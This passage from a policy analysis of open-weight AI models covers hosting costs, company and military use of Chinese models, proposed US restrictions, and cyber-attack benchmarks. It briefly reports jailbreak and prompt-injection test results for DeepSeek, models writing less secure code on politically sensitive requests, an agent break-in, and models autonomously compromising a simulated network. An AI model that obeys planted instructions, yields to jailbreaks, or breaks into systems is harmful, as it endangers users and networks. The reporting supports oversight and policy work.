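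Suppose the machines last four years, which makes $600,000 a year, and that electricity, space and staff cost another $400,000. The company then pays $1 million a year however little it uses the model. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An employee who uses 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens on each of 250 working days would cost

(0.1 × $3 + 0.02 × $15) × 250 = $150 a year

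The company would need about 6,700 such employees before its own machines became cheaper than Moonshot's service. A smaller company might still buy the machines to keep its data in-house, but it would pay much more than it would for the service.

People with ordinary computers have to accept a weaker model. Qwen 3.8-27B fits on a good laptop but scores less than half as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison of the best models for each class of hardware, the best one for a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Someone sorting e-mails or summarising a document may not notice the difference, but someone who wants an agent to work through a long programming task probably will.

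### What hosts and chip makers earn

Most users of K3 therefore go through a host, which spreads the fixed cost over many customers. Suppose a host owns the machines in the example and fills them with usage equivalent to that of 10,000 employees. At Moonshot's prices, it would take in $1.5 million a year against costs of $1 million. It would have paid nothing to train the model.

Competition among hosts should push the price down from $150 per employee towards the cost of $100. Accelerators make up 60% of that cost, and their seller keeps its money whichever host wins. Bloomberg expected K3's size to support demand for SK Hynix's memory chips and Nvidia's systems. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* for Tom's Hardware, named memory makers as the big winners.

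The companies that earn money this way are among the strongest defenders of open weights. Nvidia and other technology companies signed an open letter defending open weights. Microsoft, whose cloud sells hosted open models, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), whose signatories credit open-source software with creating "a shared foundation of knowledge" for American engineers. Companies that send customers to hosts have also become valuable. In August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy one of them, the marketplace OpenRouter.

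The developer of an open model may earn nothing from the companies that use it. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on a provider's machines in the United States, so it pays that provider and not Alibaba. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosts to negotiate an agreement, so that Moonshot can recover some of this money. If Moonshot charged the host in the example a fifth of its revenue, Moonshot would get $300,000 of the host's $500,000 profit. If competition had already brought the price down to cost, Moonshot could not charge that much unless every large host had to pay and could pass the charge on.

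### Airbnb and DoorDash

The most detailed public account of how companies use open models comes from an investigation that the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) opened in April 2026. The committees demanded documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and published their findings on 20 November. Anysphere had built Cursor's Composer 2 on a Moonshot model.

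Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Qwen is one of 13 models behind Airbnb's service agent, according to Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*, so Airbnb does not depend on Alibaba alone.

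DoorDash has tried many more Chinese models. According to company figures in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had also deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each. That threshold is low for a company of DoorDash's size, so the count is better evidence of wide experimentation than of heavy reliance. In its code-review system, DoorDash gives simpler work to Kimi K2.6 and harder tasks to an American frontier model. The company said this combination performed better and cost less than its previous set-up, according to IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*.

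All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility (Uren, 2026). American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when bought as a service. The committees did not work out what companies pay to run the models themselves, so the true saving is unknown. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of closed models with the "full flexibility" of open ones. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026).

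The chairmen of the House committees investigating DoorDash, both Republicans, want to reduce American use of Chinese models but accept that companies have good reasons to choose them. Their July letter to DoorDash, released with the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), lists price, customisation and "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". The last of these is also the argument for open models as a counterweight to the leading AI companies.

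DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model takes in, writes or proposes to do as untrusted. It checks model files against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. It allows only secure file formats, because some others can carry hidden programs, and it puts several overlapping safeguards around each model. The committees acknowledge that Airbnb's use of American machines greatly reduces the risk that its customers' data will reach China.

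Checking a file's hash can confirm that nobody has altered it since the developer published it, but it cannot detect behavior that the developer trained into the model. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. According to Yeni Şafak, the committees did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or a leak because of the models.

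DoorDash also estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while it could move most other uses almost immediately. The chairmen treat the six months as a warning of dependence and compare it with the years American phone companies needed to remove Huawei's equipment. But DoorDash could keep the old model running during those months, as long as the law allowed it.

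Companies with fewer engineers gain less from open models. Mozilla's 2026 survey of 1,411 developers found that projects using open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production than projects using closed ones. The most common obstacles were computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Developers who had given up on open models named operational problems more often than those who still used them, but they did not name cost more often. Airbnb can hire people to solve such problems, but a ten-person firm often cannot.

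### Armies and national models

The ability to run a model without its developer's consent is even more useful to an army than to a company. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions that they had built on a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no means of stopping them. Reuters publicised the paper that November, and within days Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. ChatBIT was weak evidence of a military advantage, because the researchers had fine-tuned it on only 100,000 records of military dialogue and nobody showed that the army had used it.

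Chinese military buyers now have strong models from their own country. The House committees found a July 2026 tender for an army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and another project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. A tender is evidence only of what the buyer wanted. Open weights suit armies because a model on an isolated network cannot send its developer any record of how soldiers use it.

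A strong state can get the same thing from a closed developer if the developer agrees to install its model on the state's own machines. Open weights matter more to weak states, which have less to offer a developer and cannot compel one. Almost any government can afford the hardware to run K3, about $2.4 million, even in small countries that could never have trained it. Outsiders estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B, a much smaller model, cost about seventy times as much.

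Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, on text in more than a thousand languages and released it in 2025. Apertus has one-fortieth as many weights as K3. Singapore's public programme for Southeast Asian languages, SEA-LION, adapts other developers' models. In 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier ones built on American models. India's Sarvam, the start-up that the Indian government chose in 2025 to build a national model, has started selling Chinese models, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

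Only the Swiss know everything that went into their model, while the others inherit a foreign developer's choices. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, lists the export of Chinese information control among the risks of Chinese models. Skilled users can undo some of this. In early 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors suppress. But a ministry without the staff to test a model for such censorship is unlikely to find it, let alone remove it.

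Open models also help governments that want to watch their own citizens or their critics abroad. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users wanted help with a tool for monitoring Western social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests about China to the Chinese authorities, and OpenAI's investigators believed that it ran on Llama. Even after OpenAI closed the accounts, nobody could take the Llama model away from the users.

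A rough calculation suggests how much such a tool could change. Suppose a security service collects 100 million messages a day, averaging 50 tokens each, and runs a small open model for $0.10 per million tokens. Reading all of them would cost

100,000,000 × 50 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $500 a day

Reading 100 million messages a day would take 50,000 people, each reading 2,000. A cheap model makes many mistakes, but it could pick out messages for a much smaller staff to read.

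China has its own models and no longer needs Llama. A poorer repressive government gains more from open models, because it could not have trained its own and a closed provider might have banned it. Its opponents can use open models too, for instance to translate or transcribe documents without leaving a record with any provider. Unlike its opponents, however, a government that controls the phone network has access to a whole population's messages. Open weights can therefore reduce a weak state's dependence on foreign powers while increasing its power over its citizens.

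### Māori speech, cassava leaves and home computers

Communities have gained most where they held data that no large company had collected. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it asked speakers to record themselves reading set phrases, and about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Its licence leaves control of the recordings with the communities that gave them. Te Hiku has used this control, as well as openness, to keep outsiders from profiting at the speakers' expense.

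Farmers in East Africa can use a phone app called Nuru to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without an internet connection. In a field study its developers published in 2020, Nuru correctly identified diseases and pest damage 65% of the time, compared with 40% to 58% for government farm advisers and 18% to 31% for farmers. Its accuracy rose to between 74% and 88% when it checked six leaves per plant. The developers had an interest in a good result, but they did compare Nuru with the advisers farmers would otherwise have asked.

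Models like these do one job and are tiny next to K3. Their developers needed a good collection of recordings or leaf photographs and a few skilled people, and computing was a smaller obstacle. These narrow tools do little to reduce the power of a company that sells the best general model, but they serve people that company had little commercial reason to serve.

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who run general models themselves. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Every respondent used at least one kind, so the survey doesn't measure use among the public, and its figure for open models includes developers who reach them through a host. The many downloads of lmstudio-community's repackaged models suggest there are many enthusiasts, but one person may download dozens and use none regularly.

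### Openness without computing power

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that openness alone does not spread power in AI. They wrote that a few companies control the computing power, the data, the main software tools and much of the skilled labour, and can profit from what others build on open models. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* similarly argues that anyone may download K3, but most consumers lack the computing power to use its best abilities.

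Airbnb could fine-tune a model on its support cases because it had them, and Nvidia gets paid for accelerators whichever open model a host runs. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that developers can gain power too, because wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements that attract more users. By March 2026 people had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. This effect is weaker than the number suggests, because companies like Airbnb keep their customised versions private and send nothing back to Alibaba. Alibaba still learns from the derivatives that people publish, and benefits when programmers write their tools for Qwen first.

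People gain from open models even if they never run one, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* by Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm whose start-ups use such models. It argues that if a handful of models serve the world, their owners decide "what gets built, what gets refused, and who gets access". Competition from open models limits that power. A clinic that cannot spend $2.4 million on accelerators can still buy access to K3 from a host for $150 per employee, and if that host turns it away, another may accept it. Far more companies can afford to host a large model than to train one, so the power to refuse a customer is spread much more widely than the ability to train.

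This reply holds as long as hosts are independent of one another. They are not independent when a government orders every host in its territory to refuse a customer, and most of them also depend on Nvidia for chips.

The reply also does not answer the critics' deeper complaint about who decides what AI can do. Airbnb can adapt Qwen and DoorDash can choose among 25 families of models, but neither decides which skills the next base model will have. The Swiss consortium, Te Hiku and the developers of Nuru did decide what their models learned, but none of those models is near the frontier.

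## The proposed American restrictions on Chinese open models

Hosts must obey the government of the country where they operate, and since 2025 American officials have looked for ways to use that power against Chinese open models. By early December 2026 they had not banned the models or punished any American company for using them, but they had made it harder for Chinese developers to rent the chips they need to train new models. This could reduce the supply of open models more than a ban on use would.

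### Drafts, threats and a retreat

By the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department had drafted rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios. Advisers who favoured light regulation blocked the drafts. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Commerce also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List that year. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list. The Department of Homeland Security did adopt a narrower measure, excluding DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies.

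In April 2026 the debate turned to distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and then consider putting them on the Entity List or imposing financial sanctions (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*).

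Moonshot's Kimi K3 and changes of staff in the White House strengthened the supporters of tighter limits. By late July officials had discussed

- sanctions or a trade blacklist for the Chinese developers;
- a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them;
- an executive order that would impose security requirements and legal liability on American hosts;
- limits on which models federal agencies may use;
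- public warnings about security flaws.

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated restrictions on Chinese open models for weeks with Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the proposed restrictions in private, and on 24 July many technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that a prohibition is the wrong response because network defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want the law to treat distillation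 in general as a legitimate technique and to deal separately with unlawful copying.

Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 200 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still favour restrictions on Chinese models. OpenAI signed, although the New York Times reported that it had pressed for such restrictions. OpenAI told the newspaper that progress in Chinese open models was a reason for a national framework, not a case against openness.

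The administration then backed off and turned to making American models more competitive, and in August it exempted Chinese open models from testing. Industry officials had expected no hard measures before President Xi's visit in September, so diplomacy may have mattered as much as the lobbying. But the administration did not drop the idea of discouraging use. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

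### The bill and the House report

Congress considered encouraging American open models as well as restricting Chinese ones. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. According to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would look for barriers to adopting American open models and try to remove them. It would also publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship and help with weapons, and compare their cost and performance with those of American open models. The bill would not ban the use of Chinese models.

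*Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called it a double standard to promote American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones alone. The comparison would be fairer if the Commerce Department had to publish the same security tests for American and foreign models.

The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees went further on 20 November, at the end of their seven-month inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. According to Yeni Şafak, their 12 recommendations would ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water, and stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Companies would list the models inside their products in an "AI bill of materials",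 and an independent board would investigate serious AI-related cyber incidents. The committees also recommended sharing intelligence about threats, punishing unauthorised distillation, and scrutinising American data-labelling companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories. The recommendations would not stop ordinary private companies from running Qwen or Kimi.

The recommendation that bears most directly on a frontier monopoly is a national open-weight programme. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, explains that it would give qualified American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and guaranteed customers through federal purchasing. It would also find a lawful way for them to train on the outputs of leading American models. If that worked, American open developers would have permission to use the outputs that Chinese developers are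 accused of obtaining through false accounts. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it.

In their foreword, the two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment. The House intelligence committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The comparison holds for how the products spread but is weaker on security. A telephone network depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, which give the supplier access to the network, while a model on an American host's machines needs no connection to its developer.

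### What the law can reach

Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, a government can only restrict the people who host, buy or run them, or the chips used to train new ones. Khawam (2026) concludes in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

American export law does not control public files. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted "published" models, meaning those the public can get and redistribute without limits. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule therefore covered no open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. It would not have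 helped against Chinese models anyway, since export rules govern what leaves the country.

The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 worked because Anthropic controlled the service. A similar order to Moonshot would achieve nothing, because the copies of K3 are on other people's machines. Even for a service like Anthropic's, the law is unsettled on whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply, a question raised in a Harvard Law Review essay.

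Putting a company on the Entity List does not restrict access to the files it has published. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernise the Chinese military. The listing limits what American companies may sell or send to Zhipu, including chips, but Americans could still download GLM. Hugging Face used a version of GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

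Treasury sanctions reach further, because they forbid Americans to deal with the company at all. Their effect on an open model would depend heavily on its licence. Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to sign an agreement, which sanctions would make illegal. A host of DeepSeek's R1 needs no agreement, because R1's licence already grants the necessary rights. A developer that tightens its licence to earn money from hosts therefore gives Washington a way to cut off those hosts. However, the 1977 emergency powers law on which most Treasury sanctions rest does not let a president restrict "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether the exception covers model weights.

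Commerce can also ban technology from foreign adversaries as a threat to American supply chains. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from selling or updating its software in the United States, though customers who kept the program faced no penalty. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a model file would work as well after a ban as before. A ban of that type would therefore mainly stop hosts from selling access. Hosts in other countries could continue, and they would not all need Nvidia's chips. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Alibaba and a platform using Huawei chips had K3 running on their hardware by the day after its release.

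Officials did restrict the supply of chips for future models. Since 19 November, certain data centres outside China have needed a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

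Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains mainly on rented machines abroad. Someone familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all of them would stretch the usual six months between major releases to a year or more, and would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. If Moonshot published nothing better before 1 July, its best model would then trail by

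93 + 210 = 303 days

or about ten months. That is the bad case. Moonshot is looking for machines in Europe, and it can go on releasing updates, which take much less computing power than a new base model. Z.ai, for instance, released GLM-5.4 in November on an existing model of 750 billion weights while its new model of about 3 trillion was late. Chinese developers with domestic chips are also less exposed. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been building training systems with Huawei.

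### After the midterm elections

In early December the measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek excluded from federal civilian systems | federal agencies | in force |
| Licences for overseas computing power | data centres abroad | in force since 19 November |
| Sanctions or Entity List over distillation | Chinese developers and those who deal with them | not imposed |
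| Ban on cloud business, or liability for hosts | American hosts | shelved in the summer |
| Public disclosure of use | American companies | under discussion |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Commerce Department | through subcommittee only |
| The House committees' 12 recommendations | agencies, contractors, infrastructure | not enacted |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Garbarino and Moolenaar will therefore lose their chairmanships in January, when any bill that has not passed will also lapse and must be reintroduced. Chip limits have the best prospects. After the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH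 Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

### Deterrence by uncertainty

A company may avoid Chinese models even if no rule ever arrives. Let B be its yearly saving from using the model, C the cost of replacing it in a hurry, and q the chance in a given year that a new rule forces it to do so. The company should stay away if

q × C > B

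A hypothetical bank saves $300,000 a year by building a Chinese model into its fraud checks, but would have to spend $2 million to replace the model if it were banned. A 15% chance of a ban would cancel a year's saving. A start-up that could switch models for $20,000 would not need to be as cautious, because the same saving would exceed that cost even if a ban were certain. Uncertainty about a ban therefore discourages companies from building Chinese models deep into their systems much more than it discourages casual use. Those deep uses are where open models compete most directly for the leading AI companies' business customers.

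The Decoder quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, describing how officials could "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He warned against also frightening the large cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts. An unnamed source close to the government told Axios that procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies were already producing something "slower and more durable" than a ban.

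July's threats had no obvious effect on developers. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the House figures that Uren cites. But OpenRouter's customers can change models in minutes, so their choices are weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Airbnb's response is closer to what the theory predicts. In November it stressed to Reuters that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses only a few Chinese ones. Even if that is accurate, the statement may show that Airbnb expects being associated with Chinese models to hurt it.

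### Protection from rivals or from risk

Critics of the closed laboratories see these proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies get the government to write rules that suit them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" over its support for AI safety laws. In July 2026 executives at Nvidia and other companies similarly feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to restrict Chinese models and so lock in their own lead. Both companies stand to gain if their cheapest competitors disappear. Brookings adds that a market of a few closed providers makes future capture more likely, since those providers would have the most influence over the next rules.

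The opponents have interests too, since they sell the chips and computing power that open models use. Google fits the simplest version of the capture argument poorly, because it lobbied against a ban that would protect the leading closed models it sells.

The House committees argue that Chinese developers are subject to Beijing's authority, and that their models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. The best public evidence comes from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, which examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted in material they were reading. One of the American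 models was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so releasing the weights does not by itself explain the gap. The tests found weak safeguards in models that are now old, but no sign of deliberate sabotage. Uren calls the House report's account of the specific dangers "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the risks of relying on Chinese models with the risk that criminals will misuse them. The developer's nationality matters if the concern is hidden behaviour, censorship or dependence on Beijing, and keeping the models out of defence networks and power stations is a sensible response. The chairmen's July letter asked for that kind of limit, with safeguards for "sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. But criminals could attack networks just as well with an American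 open model of the same ability, and banning law-abiding American companies from using Chinese models would not stop them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he prefers controls based on risk to a blanket ban. That is consistent with the company's support for open models without dangerous capabilities, and with the chip limits and action against distillation that it also wants. But risk-based controls require someone to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and a laboratory that sells closed models has an interest in a low threshold.

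Several outside experts also reject a ban but disagree about what should replace it. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) would require safety tests of every model wherever it was made, which would leave no room for the August exemption. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) rejects both a ban and indifference, and proposes testing first, then standards, then restrictions. Brookings compares a ban to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, after which American buyers paid more for a smaller choice while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. The comparison fits AI models well on price and choice, but is less certain on foreign markets, because Chinese carmakers would probably have expanded abroad without the tariffs.

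### Laws for all developers

A safety law that applies regardless of nationality can still burden open release, since a developer of open weights cannot monitor or correct the copies. California nearly enacted such a law in 2024, Senate Bill 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to be able to shut the model down, though legislators narrowed this duty to copies under the developer's control, which answered the most obvious objection from open-model developers. Those developers could still object that they might be liable for what strangers did with their weights.

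No open model of the time came near the threshold; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 4 × 10^25 operations to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it covered models based only on their size and cost and could give people a false sense of security while smaller models did harm.

The laws that followed rely on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law bans publishing weights. The laws also wouldn't cover today's Chinese models if outside estimates are right, because the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations and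 Moonshot's revenue in June was below the limit.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It excuses general-purpose models from some paperwork if they have a free and open-source licence and public weights, though their developers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft, whether or not the weights are public. A Chinese model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is over that threshold. Kimi K3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some users to sign a separate commercial agreement. The Commission can fine a developer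 or order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

Washington may still adopt something stricter. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The government would have to block an open model before publication. An American developer would wait for the decision, but a Chinese one could publish first, and Washington would then have to deal with the hosts. The new majority may prefer a different bill. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules.

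### The safe-harbour proposal

Restrictions on Chinese models reduce the choice of open models unless someone else supplies replacements. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a way to get the leading American laboratories to supply them. The laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation without facing charges of collusion. Gupta, Fuller and Speer would grant it only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. They think many developers choose Qwen or DeepSeek because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, and so hard to plan around.

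The schedule is the valuable part because it would prevent reversals like Meta's. A binding commitment from several laboratories would also add producers outside Beijing's control, and the evaluations would address some of the fears about dangerous capabilities.

The leading laboratories have the most to lose by publishing, so they would accept only if they valued cooperation very highly. They may not need the bargain, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information about distillation in April 2026, according to The Straits Times, without the protection they were asking for. A laboratory that did sign would have good reason to publish the weakest model that counted as "capable". The scheme would then produce a steady supply of American open models for routine work, much weaker than those the laboratories kept for themselves.

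## Cyber attack and defence: what a lag of months is worth

Criminals can use an open model for attacks whichever country it comes from, and nobody can cut off their access. Testers have therefore begun to measure how far open models trail at breaking into computers, and in 2026 the lag was about four to seven months. A slightly older model can do much of the routine work of security, but in an attack on a well-defended network the second-best side may get nothing. Cybersecurity is therefore a hard test of the claim that a model some months behind can limit what the leader can do.

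### Measuring the lag at hacking

The fullest comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, on two kinds of task.

The first was a set of 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were within reach of a technically minded novice, and eight usually required an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each problem, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. Open models released between January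 and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months in AISI's unpublished tests.

The second kind of task was a simulated break-in. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a closed model of that age that had not been at the frontier.

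AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. When a model stalls partway, the testers cannot tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump that closed models made in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

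The table shows that jump, using results AISI published in April, figures from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete break-ins in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | closed | 22 | 3 |
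| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | closed | no figure | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | closed | no figure | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | open | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models in July 2026 | closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 was slightly ahead of a closed model from February and behind one from April, so it trails closed models by three to five months. Its one success means that anyone with the hardware can now run a model that sometimes takes over a small, badly defended network by itself. But the range has no human defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms.

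On a harder skill, K3 was much further behind. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is an attacker running any code they choose on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

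Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap in August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures, in which the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0%. In October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index built from cyber benchmarks, longer than the four months it had found for general ability. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their figures are poor evidence that the cyber lag grew over the summer. Still, a single lag in months doesn't show that open models had nearly caught up at finding flaws while remaining well behind at exploiting them.

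### From months to ability

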